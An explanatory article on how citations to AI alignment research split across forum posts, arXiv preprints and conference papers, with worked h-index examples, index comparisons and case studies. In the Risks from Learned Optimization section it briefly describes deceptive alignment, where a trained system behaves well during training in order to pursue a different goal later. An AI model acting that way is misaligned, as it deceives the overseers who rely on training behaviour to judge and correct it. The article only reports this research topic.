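# Citation splitting between alignment forum posts and their later arXiv or conference versions

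## How alignment research is published and how its citations are counted

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. They first publish many of their results as posts on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some of these results appear again later, usually revised, as arXiv preprints or machine learning conference papers. Anyone who builds on such a result can cite the post, the preprint or the conference paper, and citation databases do not always add the three counts together.

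### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded in 2009 for readers of his long series of blog posts on how to reason well. Rationality is still the official focus, according to the site's *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, but discussion of AI safety has grown as AI has advanced. Moderators read every newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live, and they set a higher bar for newcomers who want to write about AI. An approved user's posts normally appear without further checks by staff, but a 2026 policy, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, restricts machine-written text. Authors must put such text in labelled blocks, and software automatically rejects posts that it scores as too likely to contain unlabelled machine writing.

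The Alignment Forum is smaller and stricter. The LessWrong team launched it on 29 October 2018, after a trial version that July, to replace an older site called the Agent Foundations Forum. These dates come from the reference entry *AI Alignment Forum* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In 2021 the team described the rules in *Welcome & FAQ!*. Between 50 and 100 members could post directly and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. To become a member, a person needed several existing members to be excited about their work; working on alignment for a living was not enough. Everyone else could submit to a queue and expect a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a refusal.

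A submission to the Alignment Forum was published on LessWrong immediately, even if the Forum later rejected it. The two sites share a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so one post can have two web addresses and a reader may cite either.

Neither forum sends posts to referees. Readers judge a post after it is public, by voting and commenting. Votes raise or lower the post's score, called karma, and votes from users with more karma count for more. The score affects how prominently the site displays the post. LessWrong's standard advice is to upvote whatever one wants to see more of, so a high score reflects demand for similar posts as well as quality. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate karma score.

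The forum's founders regarded this "distributed rating of quality" as a kind of peer review. The comparison is partly right, because the comments are public and fast and often come from people who know the subject. But nobody has to read a given post, nobody can make the author correct a mistake, and the process produces no final judgment. For citation purposes, a forum post is research without an editor or formal peer review, even if many experts have debated it in the comments.

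### arXiv and the conferences

arXiv (the name sounds like "archive") is a free online repository where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some neighbouring fields post their papers, mostly before any referee has seen them. A paper in that state is a preprint. arXiv has moderators, who are volunteers with expertise in the subject, but moderation is not peer review. As arXiv explains in *Volunteer Moderators*, they make quick checks that a submission is in the right subject area and would plausibly interest professional researchers. If it looks acceptable the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up. Nobody verifies the results. Moderators do turn some submissions away, including forum posts that authors had converted into PDFs.

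arXiv attracts researchers because it is fast. Scientific American reported, before the current surge in submissions, that papers typically appeared on arXiv within a day, while authors often waited half a year or more for a journal. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, partly because of AI tools. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap. Few researchers finish more than two papers a month, but the cap prevents anyone from moving a large backlog of forum posts to arXiv at once.

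In machine learning, the most prestigious place to publish is usually a conference and not a journal. Two of the largest are NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, and ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. Both run once a year and select papers in much the same way:

1. Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, with their names removed.
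2. Several reviewers, who are researchers in the field and often have submissions of their own in the same round, read the paper, write comments and give it a score.
3. The authors answer the reviews, and the reviewers may change their scores.
4. A more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reviews and the answers and recommends acceptance or rejection.
5. The programme chairs make the final decision.

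ICLR and NeurIPS reject most submissions. ICLR publishes submissions and reviews online, including those for rejected papers, while NeurIPS keeps rejected papers private by default. Accepted papers appear in the conference's proceedings, which computer science hiring committees readily recognise. Both conferences also let authors post the same paper on arXiv, and most do, so a conference paper nearly always has a preprint.

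### Why the post comes first

Some alignment results first appear in a forum post, sometimes before the experiments are complete. Commenters point out errors and earlier research that the author missed. The author, often with new collaborators, then runs more experiments, adds a discussion of related research, formats the result as a scientific article and uploads it to arXiv. They submit the same text, or something close to it, to NeurIPS or ICLR. If it is accepted, the conference paper appears some months later, perhaps under a different title. The post, the preprint and the conference paper are then three versions of one work, where "work" means the research contribution itself. Many posts never become preprints, and sometimes a team finishes a paper first and then writes a forum post to announce it.

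Researchers who post on forums first mostly give speed as the reason. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes this case in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. He said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. That delay matters a lot to someone who expects human-level AI within a few years. Forums also offer quick, detailed discussion, which is rare in traditional venues, according to the article.

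In *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post, Krueger (2023), a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, urged alignment researchers to make their work legible to academics. He had asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in machine learning venues. They usually answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

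Commenters on Krueger's post debated whether those answers hold up. One thought that for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would cut the amount of research done by half or more. Another replied that authors deceive themselves about this trade-off, because what feels like progress on a forum might fail peer review for duplicating research the author has never heard of. The same commenter suggested arXiv as a compromise that offers much of the benefit of formal publication without the wait for referees, but with less feedback. These are the opinions of people who already read and write on LessWrong, and nobody in the exchange measured anything. The comments are decent evidence of what motivates forum authors, but they don't reliably show how much research time a conference paper takes.

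### How much research sits on each side

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, the best-known attempt to collect the field's literature, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, along with blogs, reports, newsletters and interview transcripts. They took the posts used in their analysis from the web on 21 March 2022. For the arXiv papers, they extended a 2020 bibliography by hand.

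The ratio of three posts to every paper exaggerates the forum's share. In Kirchner and colleagues' collection, the number of arXiv papers per year fell sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising, so they suspected that they had missed recent papers. To test this, they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on papers from arXiv's main AI section. With the newly found papers included, alignment research on arXiv was growing about as fast as the Alignment Forum. The forum also welcomes summaries of older research and informal discussion, and its posts include both alongside new results.

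The corpus paper treats the forum and arXiv as non-redundant sources, and its methods section describes no step for matching a post with its own preprint, so a result published in both places would count twice. The corpus therefore shows roughly how much text each venue held in early 2022, but not how many works existed in more than one version.

Theoretical topics, such as the conceptual foundations of alignment, tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, while applied topics, such as the training of language models, tended to appear on arXiv. Forum posts usually had one author or a handful, while some arXiv papers had more than sixty. Kirchner and colleagues attributed part of this difference in author numbers to the forum's software, which did not let all users list several authors until 2019. The way citations to forum posts are counted therefore mainly affects theoretical research by people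 working alone or in small groups.

### Citations, records and the h-index

A citation is a reference from one document to another, normally an entry in the list of references at the end of a paper. It shows that the citing author found the earlier document worth mentioning, if only to disagree with it. Forum authors usually refer to one another with hyperlinks in the text instead. Citing a forum post in a formal paper has also been awkward. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a LessWrong post from January 2023, complained that the sites offered no easy support for it.

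A citation index is a database that counts the citations in papers' reference lists. The most familiar is Google Scholar, which gathers scholarly documents from across the web. Semantic Scholar is a free index from the Allen Institute for AI, and Web of Science is a subscription service that covers a selected set of journals and proceedings. All three follow a similar basic procedure. The index obtains a paper, finds its reference list, and splits each entry into parts such as author, title, year and place of publication. It then searches its existing records for a document that matches those parts and, if it finds one, adds a citation to that document's record.

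A record is a single entry in an index, with its own citation count. Ideally each work has exactly one record, but an index can match versions only by their titles, names and dates, so it may give two versions of the same work separate records. The count also depends on which documents the index covers, so the same paper can have a smaller total in Web of Science than in Google Scholar even if neither index has made an error.

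Counts for single records feed into counts for people. The most common of these is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that the researcher has h records with at least h citations each. To compute it, one sorts the records from most cited to least cited, so that the counts run c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ c₃ and so on, and finds the last position k at which cₖ is still at least k. Take an invented researcher with five papers, each with one record:

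| Position | Citations | At least as many citations as the position? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 1 | No |

The h-index is 3, because three papers have at least three citations each but fewer than four have at least four. The total of 28 citations is not used directly. Ten more citations to the first paper would not change the h-index, but one more to the fourth would raise it to 4. Because the h-index depends heavily on a few citations and little on the rest, a citation database that files one of those few in the wrong place changes the result.

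Hiring committees and funders look at citation counts. Trueblood and colleagues (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, argue for changes to the system but acknowledge that academic credit often rests on prestigious publications and metrics such as citations. A hiring committee may open each candidate's Google Scholar profile, and a funder may do the same for applicants from a field it does not know well. An alignment researcher with years of influential forum posts but only two preprints can look like a beginner on Google Scholar.

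Surveys of a field also rely on citations, sometimes indirectly. Kirchner and colleagues built their comparison group of 1,679 ordinary AI papers by following references from the alignment papers they already had. They also mapped the field with SPECTER, a language model trained partly on citations to measure how similar papers are. They included Alignment Forum posts by copying them directly from the web. A survey that looked for alignment research only by following references between arXiv papers would have missed most of those posts.

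Counting citations would be simple if each work had one version. When a result exists as a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper, how do its citations divide among the three? How much of the total does an index show? Does forum research count in machine learning only after it is published again?

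## What citation splitting is

Citation splitting is the division of a work's citations among its versions, so that no single version's count shows the total. Computing the total is simple once it is settled which texts are versions of the same work. That is harder to decide, because a later paper may repeat a forum post, extend it or merely start from it.

### Computing the total

Write C(v) for the set of papers that cite version v. If a work exists as a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper, its true total is the number of papers that appear in at least one of the three sets:

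total = |C(post) ∪ C(preprint) ∪ C(conference paper)|

The symbol ∪ joins the sets into one, called their union, and the vertical bars stand for the number of members. A paper that cites both the post and the preprint belongs to two of the sets but appears in the union only once. Adding the three separate counts would count it twice, so the sum is larger than the true total whenever a paper cites more than one version.

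Take an invented work. Twenty papers cite the forum post, 70 cite the preprint and 40 cite the conference paper. Ten papers cite both the post and the preprint, and there is no other overlap. The separate counts add up to 130, and removing the ten duplicates leaves a true total of 120. What a reader sees depends on how the index treats the versions:

| What the index does | What a reader sees |
|---|---|
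| Adds the three counts | 130 |
| Merges all three versions | 120 |
| Merges the preprint and the conference paper, has no record of the post | 110 |
| Keeps the preprint and the conference paper apart, has no record of the post | 70 and 40 |

The index that shows 110 leaves out all 20 citations to the post, but its total is only 10 too low because ten of those 20 citing papers also cite the preprint. Finding this overlap requires the lists of citing papers, since the three counts alone don't reveal it. In the last row, a reader who opens the preprint's record sees 70 citations, or 58% of the total, and may not notice that the conference paper has its own record.

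*h-Index manipulation by undoing merges* (van Bevern, Komusiewicz and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of counting citations to merged records. The first is the plain sum, and the second is the union, which Google Scholar uses. The strictest method also discards citations between versions of the same work, and it counts each of the author's other works at most once, even if several of its versions cite the merged record. This matters a little for forum research, because a preprint that cites its own forum post adds a citation to the union although nobody new has used the work.

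The right count depends on its purpose, and it isn't always the union. *The case for citation count ranges* (2026) uses Carl von Clausewitz's *On War*, first published in German in 1832, to show how widely counts can differ. A strict search of Web of Science for the original edition found 43 citing works in June 2026. A search that also accepted other editions and accurately titled translations found 689. The smaller number suits a historian who wants to know who still cites the 1832 text, and the larger one suits someone measuring the book's influence. Similarly, a study of how often machine learning authors cite forums needs C(post), while a hiring committee judging a researcher's influence needs the union.

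### How splitting changes an h-index

Suppose a researcher has five works with five citations each, which gives an h-index of 5. If a citation index splits one of those works into two records, with three citations on one and two on the other, only four records have at least five citations, and the h-index falls to 4.

Splitting can also raise an h-index. A researcher with two works, cited six times and three times, has an h-index of 2. If the six citations divide evenly between two records, the counts become 3, 3 and 3, and the h-index rises to 3.

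Splitting a work's citations between two records can lower or raise a researcher's h-index. The h-index falls when the researcher needed the combined record to reach the citation threshold and neither part reaches it. It rises when both parts reach a threshold that the researcher had missed by one record. The change is never more than one point, because the split changes the number of records that reach any given threshold by at most one.

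A researcher with split records therefore can't assume that the splitting has lowered their h-index. Merging versions may lower it, and some authors could undo merges on purpose to raise it. Van Bevern and colleagues set out to study this last possibility.

### Other reasons a count can be too low

An uncounted citation is one that cites a version the index has no record of. In the invented example, ten papers cite only the forum post, so an index without a record of the post counts none of those ten citations. Merging can't recover them until someone gets the post into the index.

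Google Scholar normally gathers the web copies of a paper under one master record, but it leaves some citations outside that record as strays, as Harzing (2022) explains in *Stray citations*. Usually the citing author has misspelled a name or title or given the wrong page number, or the software has misread the reference. Most strays have only a few citations each. Harzing also found strays in Web of Science, where the two editions of Geert Hofstede's management book *Culture's Consequences* had more than 8,700 and more than 5,500 citations. Over 100 additional records referred to the same editions, some under titles such as "CULTURES CIONSEQUENC".

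Hofstede's book shows both problems. If the editions are versions of one work, the division into counts of 8,700 and 5,500 is splitting, and the hundred faulty records are strays. Perfect spelling would remove most of the strays but would not combine the two large counts, so splitting can happen even when every author cites the work correctly.

A displaced citation goes to a later version even though the citing author relied on the earlier one or could have cited it. For example, a researcher might learn a method from a forum post, find the conference version while writing up, and cite only that. The work's true total stays the same, since the researcher's paper is in the union of citing papers either way, but the post's own count is one lower than it might have been. No index can detect this, because a reference list records only what an author cited, not what they read.

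Sometimes an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing any source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation." Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) tried to measure this in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*. They used software to find phrases in the full text of papers that point clearly to particular founding papers, then looked for papers that used such a phrase without citing any of those founding papers. They called these hidden citations and found them in 343 physics topics. In four topics that they examined closely, hidden citations made up 35% to 66% of all the credit they could detect.

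Meng and colleagues also found that the more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely any one of them was to cite its source. For individual founding papers, they estimated roughly one hidden citation for every ordinary one. They called this estimate provisional because their method identifies topics and then has to divide the credit among papers. They found hidden citations even for discoveries as recent as 2016. Outside physics, *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* reports that 41% of the 10,123 articles that mention the UK Biobank, a large health database, cite none of the papers that introduced it.

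Distinctive coined terms in alignment, such as "mesa-optimizer" and "logit lens", are the most likely to be used without a citation, because readers can recognise the source anyway. A paper that uses one of these terms without citing any version of its source belongs to none of the sets C(v), so even an index with a perfect record of every version would miss it.

Credit can also move to another work. For most of the topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60% of the hidden citations came from papers that cited a review, an extension or other work that itself cited the founding paper. A similar shift in alignment research is splitting if the later text is a version of the earlier one, but not if it is a successor work, meaning a new contribution that builds on the earlier one.

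### When two texts are versions of one work

Two texts are versions of one work if at least some of the same people present the same main result in both as their own contribution, so that someone who needs that result could cite either text. This test is more reliable than comparing titles, author lists, results or wording alone, because authors change titles, reorder their names and revise their wording, and different teams reproduce one another's results.

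The authors' own description of how the two texts are related is good evidence. They may call one text a version of the other or credit it as earlier research. Three well-known cases from alignment show how this test works.

### Risks from Learned Optimization

A trained AI system may pursue an objective different from the one its designers trained it on. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and coined the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where a learned model is itself an optimizer. They published the analysis on arXiv and as five forum posts under the shorter title *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which they describe as a "sequence version of the paper".

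The *Risks from Learned Optimization* posts and paper appear to be the same work by almost every comparison. Each post corresponds to a section of the paper. The introduction to the sequence repeats the paper's abstract nearly word for word, except that the authors introduce their new term "in this sequence" instead of "in this paper". The acknowledgements in the opening post, *Risks from Learned Optimization: Introduction*, contain the same change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the research, lists *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* as one paper available on arXiv, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong.

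The sequence is not among the 35 entries in the paper's bibliography. Hubinger and colleagues do cite several forum posts by Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but they probably saw no reason to cite a second copy of their own text. The omission is consistent with the two texts being one work, though in other papers a missing reference to an earlier post might suggest a failure to give credit.

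Someone interested only in deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later, may cite just the post on that subject. Each of the five posts has its own web address, so a search for citations to the sequence's main page would miss citations to the individual posts. The simplest solution is to treat the whole sequence as one version, so that C(sequence) is the set of papers that cite the main page or any of the posts, with each paper counted once.

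### The sparse autoencoder report

The sparse autoencoder case is less clear. A neural network seems to represent more concepts, or features, than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In a forum post, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried to separate these features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to reproduce another network's internal activity while a penalty keeps most of its own units inactive.

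The three researchers generated artificial data from known features, and the autoencoder recovered those features. The results from a small language model differed enough from the artificial case that they wanted more experiments. They described the findings as preliminary and incomplete and said they were sharing them early so that others could build on them.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to two language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. On an automated measure, the features they found were more interpretable than those from alternative methods, although the advantage shrank in the later layers. The paper's five authors include Sharkey but not Braun or Millidge.

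The paper is a successor to the report rather than another version of it, because their main results differ. The report shows that the method recovers known features from artificial data, while the paper shows that it finds interpretable features in real language models. Cunningham and colleagues write that they are "building on" the report and that it motivated their work. They also cite it, rather than an experiment of their own, as evidence that the method can recover known features, so an author who needs that evidence has to cite the report. There is still a case for treating them as versions of one work, since they share a method and an author, and the paper succeeds with language models where the report had only partial results.

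Some later authors also seem to treat the report and the paper as separate works. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) lists them as separate references, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites them side by side. This is weak support, because it comes from only two papers and people sometimes cite two versions of the same work. Both papers date the report to 2022, while Cunningham and colleagues date it to 2023. An index that matches references by year could therefore fail to link all of these citations to the same report.

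Two documents can report the same result without being versions of the same work. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, written by other researchers, describes a successful repeat of the report's artificial-data experiment. It confirms the report's result but is a separate contribution. Two documents by the same authors are also separate works if the later one reports something new. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, a short post linking to a set of slides, has the same authors as the report and continues their project.

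Cunningham and colleagues' paper has several versions that differ in title and author order, so neither reliably identifies it. The forum post is titled *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, with "Directions" in place of "Features". Hoagy Cunningham is the first author on arXiv and on a NeurIPS workshop poster, but the ICLR version is cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). One author appears as Logan Riggs on arXiv and as Logan Smith at ICLR.

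These differences carry over into later reference lists. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites the ICLR version with Huben first, while *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* cites the preprint with Cunningham first. A reader who saw only the authors and dates might think the two citations refer to different papers.

The text changed as well. A commenter on the forum post complained that the paper had no related work section and listed research the team had missed. One of the authors promised to add more background, and the arXiv paper now has a related work section that cites three of the commenter's suggestions. The main result did not change, so the revised paper is still a version of the same work.

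### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model passes text through a series of layers and converts the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. In 2020 the pseudonymous LessWrong author nostalgebraist applied that conversion to the outputs of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the resulting predictions gradually approached the model's final answer.

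Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens was unreliable on several later models. In one model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions at most layers differed from the final output by about 4 to 5 bits, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The final outputs of a small and a large model from another family differed by less than 0.01 bits. The team therefore added a correction for each layer. If h is the layer's output, the new method is

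TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

where A is a matrix and b a vector, both of which the researchers train separately for each layer. If A leaves h unchanged and b is zero, the formula gives the logit lens again. The older method is therefore a special case of the newer one.

This close mathematical relationship might make the tuned lens look like a revised edition of the logit lens. Comparing authors doesn't quite settle whether it is one, because a pseudonymous author could reappear under a real name. Author order doesn't help either, since it varies even between citations of the tuned lens paper by Belrose and colleagues. arXiv lists Igor Ostrovsky second, while the citation supplied by FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, lists Zach Furman second.

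The tuned lens paper is a successor work to nostalgebraist's 2020 post on the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues credit the logit lens to nostalgebraist, state that they build on it, and devote a section to how it works and where it fails. Nobody could cite the post for their main result, which is that the tuned lens predicts the model's final output better than the logit lens does.

A citation to the tuned lens paper doesn't count toward the logit lens post's total, even if the citing author first learned the idea from the post. Anyone who wants to credit the original method still has to cite the forum post, which has many citations even though it was never republished as a paper.

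## How citation indexes handle several versions of one work

*The case for citation count ranges* points out that a citation count exists only once an index has processed references in bulk, and that indexes differ in what they cover, how they match references and what they count as a citation. For a work with several versions, the count depends on whether the index can parse each reference, match it to the right record and identify which records belong to the same work.

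### From a reference to a count

Suppose a paper on language models cites the post that introduced the logit lens:

> nostalgebraist. interpreting GPT: the logit lens. LessWrong, 2020.

Software first splits this string into its parts, then looks for a matching record. Henneken and colleagues' *Effect of E-printing on Citation Rates in Astronomy and Physics* (2006) calls these two steps together "resolving" a reference. The paper uses data from the Astrophysics Data System (ADS), NASA's index for astronomy and physics. If ADS has no matching record in its database, it doesn't count the citation.

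Matching a reference to a record is much easier when they share an identifier. Most journal articles and many conference papers have a DOI, a permanent code that the publisher registers, and every arXiv preprint has an arXiv number. Without a shared identifier, the software has to measure how similar the titles and author lists are.

Google does not publish the rules that Google Scholar uses for this. Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich (2023), in *PreprintResolver*, do publish theirs. Their tool takes an arXiv number and searches four databases for a peer-reviewed version of the same paper, so it faces the same problem as an index that has to decide whether two records are versions of one work. It proceeds roughly as follows:

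1. It looks up the arXiv number or the DOI, if the database allows this and the preprint has a DOI.
2. If that fails, it searches for the title.
3. It discards any result that is only the preprint again, lacks a venue or publication type, or has a conflicting DOI.
4. If the database did not link the result to the arXiv number directly, the tool compares the titles. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one title into the other, and divides by the length of the longer title. The answer must be below 0.05.
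5. For the same results, it compares the authors. The number of matching authors, divided by the length of the longer author list, must be above 0.70.

Results with a direct link skip the last two checks. Titles and authors can change during publication, so Bloch and colleagues regard a link in the database as better evidence than similar wording.

The title rule is strict enough to reject two titles that differ by one word. Cunningham and colleagues' paper on sparse autoencoders has "Features" in its title where the forum post has "Directions". Turning one word into the other takes seven edits, and the longer title has 75 characters, so the difference is 7/75, or about 0.09. For *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the arXiv title adds 37 characters to the forum title's 31, so the difference is 37/68, or about 0.54. A slightly looser limit would accept the sparse autoencoder titles, but one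 loose enough for *Risks from Learned Optimization* would also merge many unrelated papers.

Once an index has matched two records as versions of one work, it can pool the papers that cite them. It also has to match versions among the citing papers, since a paper that appears first on arXiv and then in a journal could count as two citations to everything in its reference list. *Creation and use of Citations in the ADS* describes how ADS handled this after it began including references from arXiv in March 2005. When ADS matches a preprint to a journal article that has its own references, it stops counting the preprint's references as citations. ADS also adopted a rule that removes the references of preprints that are more than a year old and still unpublished. In alignment research, that rule would discard the citations made by every paper that never got beyond arXiv.

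### Why forum posts are hard to match

The logit lens reference causes trouble at the first step because parsing software is generally designed for a surname and initials, and "nostalgebraist" is a single lower-case word. The place of publication is a website, which different authors may call "LessWrong", "AI Alignment Forum" or "blog post". In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer asked LessWrong to add a citation tool, and a commenter replied that usernames in author lists were awkward and seemed hard to fix.

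Usernames also interfere with matching. If someone publishes a post under a pseudonym and a preprint under their real name, the two author lists have no name in common, even when the titles are identical. The lists can differ even with real names, because a forum author often finds collaborators before writing the paper. A post by one person and a paper by that person and four others share one author out of five, or 20%, far below Bloch and colleagues' 70%.

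Forum posts normally have neither a DOI nor an arXiv number. The nearest equivalent is the web address, but a post on the Alignment Forum also has an address on LessWrong, and software that compares addresses as plain text would treat them as two documents. Authors can also change a post's title after others have cited it, and earlier references then no longer match the page. Preprints change titles too, but arXiv keeps a numbered history of the versions, which software can use to match the old and new titles.

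Indexes most often fail to merge versions because nothing links them. arXiv asks authors to add the published paper's DOI or journal reference to the preprint's page, but many don't. Bloch and colleagues found that 306,634 of the 393,434 computer science preprints on arXiv in January 2023, or 78%, had neither. Their tool found a published version for 603 of 1,000 such preprints. They checked 100 of those 603 by hand, and all had at least one plausible match, though a few also had a wrong one. Neither the DOI field nor the journal reference field is meant for linking a preprint to an earlier forum post.

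### What each index does

Google Scholar automatically groups versions of a work but misses some pairs, which authors with a profile can merge by hand. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used citation counts collected from Google Scholar in August and September 2019. Where a preprint and its published version had separate records, the study added the two counts, so a work citing both would be counted twice.

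Besides distorting the h-index, duplicate records may make the number of articles too high and the average number of citations per article too low, according to *Duplicate results*, a help page for the citation analysis program Publish or Perish. The program lets users merge the duplicates. In the comments on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, the owner of the website gwern.net described periodically merging records within Google Scholar that it had treated as different works, and checking every search result for "gwern" to find papers that use the site's datasets. Few forum authors are likely to do this much checking and merging.

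According to Bloch and colleagues, Semantic Scholar often links an arXiv number directly to the published version, so a search for the preprint leads to the conference paper's record. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used Semantic Scholar to study whether posting a paper on arXiv before review improves its chances at ICLR. They counted citations from the day each paper first became public, on arXiv or elsewhere, so that early preprints would not look more influential just because they had been available for longer. This count makes sense only if it includes citations from the months when the preprint was the only version. The study is therefore consistent with Semantic Scholar joining the records of different versions, although it did not test this.

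OpenAlex is a free index launched in 2022. When Bloch and colleagues described it in mid-2023, its entry for a paper could list arXiv as an additional source, which suggests that one entry could cover both versions. Users could not yet look up a paper by its arXiv number, so Bloch and colleagues' tool searched by DOI or title.

Web of Science and Scopus both had preprint records by July 2026, when *The case for citation count ranges* appeared, but each creates a separate record when the paper comes out in a journal. The two records have separate citation counts, and users have no easy way to see the combined total. Some preprints have hundreds of citations that someone looking at the journal version's record would not notice.

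*Open, but Uncounted* (Donner, 2026) reports that Scopus has listed preprints on author profiles since 2021 but excludes them from its metrics because it regards the peer-reviewed article as the official form of the research. It also reports that Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, launched a separate Preprint Citation Index in 2023, at first with documents from five platforms.

Physicists solved much of this problem long ago. ADS gathers citations to the arXiv and journal versions under one record. SPIRES, an older database for high-energy physics, also treated the two versions as one because researchers in that field relied so heavily on preprints. Web of Science and Scopus therefore separate the versions largely because of a choice about what should count, though matching errors would remain if they changed their policy.

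dblp, a large bibliography of computer science, lists the arXiv and conference versions of a paper as separate publications and never merges them, since people can cite each one individually. This is reasonable, because a merged record could no longer show which version an author meant. The argument for separate records is weaker for citation counts. Donner points to research that found most preprints nearly indistinguishable from the published articles, and concludes that a citation to either shows the same influence. That conclusion fits preprints and their conference versions better than it fits forum posts and their preprints, because authors often add experiments and rewrite the text when they turn a post into a preprint.

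| Index | Preprint and published version | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Usually one record, though some pairs stay separate | 2019 to 2020 |
| Semantic Scholar | Often one record | 2023 |
| OpenAlex | One entry can list both sources | 2023 |
| Web of Science | Separate records and counts | July 2026 |
| Scopus | Separate records and counts | July 2026 |
| ADS | One record | 2006 |

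### How many citations go missing

Donner measured how many citations published papers lose under Web of Science's policy. He searched an October 2024 copy of the database for references that Web of Science had not linked to any record. He kept the roughly 4.4 million that named one of ten preprint platforms, such as arXiv or bioRxiv, or contained a phrase such as "working paper". He then looked for published papers with the same author name, a very similar title and a publication year no earlier than the one in the reference.

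He found a published version for 1,121,172 of the references, about a quarter. These references belonged to 393,705 papers, an average of 2.8 missing citations each. The same papers had about 18.9 million ordinary citations, so the missing ones made up a little over 5% of the total.

The average hides large differences. For about 56,000 papers, or 14% of those affected, the missing citations outnumbered the ones that Web of Science counted. These papers had an average of one ordinary citation and 3.6 missing ones. At the other end, some of the most famous papers in machine learning had lost thousands:

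| Paper | Counted by Web of Science | Missing preprint citations | Missing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention Is All You Need* | 52,971 | 2,938 | 5% |
| *BERT* | 28,357 | 10,666 | 27% |
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | 3,531 | 1,614 | 31% |
| *RoBERTa* | 2,901 | 4,842 | 63% |
| *Segment Anything* | 385 | 970 | 72% |

The shares are approximate, since a paper that cites both versions appears in both columns. But *RoBERTa*, which describes an improved way to train the language model BERT, looks much less influential in Web of Science than it is. It has fewer Web of Science citations than *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, but more when preprint citations are included.

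Donner found that 29% of preprint citations dated from the year of the preprint and 34% from the year after, while only about 6% came five or more years later. One would expect this pattern if authors cite the preprint while it is the only version and then switch to the published one. A field that builds on new results within months, as alignment research does, will therefore tend to produce many preprint citations.

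The 1.1 million is a minimum. Donner notes that the strict conditions he set to avoid false matches miss papers whose first author or title changed too much. The sparse autoencoder paper, for example, lists Cunningham first on arXiv and Huben first at ICLR. The study also leaves out most citations to forum posts, because neither LessWrong nor the Alignment Forum was among its ten platforms. The search would have included a reference to a post only if the citing author described the post as a preprint or working paper.

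Lin and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed versions of 141,961 computer science preprints posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017. About 66% had appeared under the same title and 11% under a different one, so roughly one in seven of the published papers had changed its title. One preprint on segmenting medical images of rectal cancer had four titles in four arXiv versions, and comparing spelling would not connect the first, *Fully Convolutional Network-based Multi-Task Learning for Rectum and Rectal Cancer Segmentation*, with the last, *Reducing the Model Variance of Rectal Cancer Segmentation Network*.

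Lin and colleagues found such pairs by training a language model to judge whether two titles described the same paper, and by requiring the preprint's first author to be credited on the published version. The method was right on 78% of test pairs, compared with 50% for an older method based on similar wording. At that accuracy, the 11% is a rough estimate, but it is still a useful warning for forum research, where authors have more reason to change a title because one that works on LessWrong may look out of place at a conference.

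An index also cannot merge two versions of a work if it covers only one of them. Bloch and colleagues cite an earlier study that matched 64% of all arXiv preprints to articles in Web of Science but fewer than 20% of those in computer science. Lin and colleagues explain that the study left out most computer science conference papers because Web of Science did not index them.

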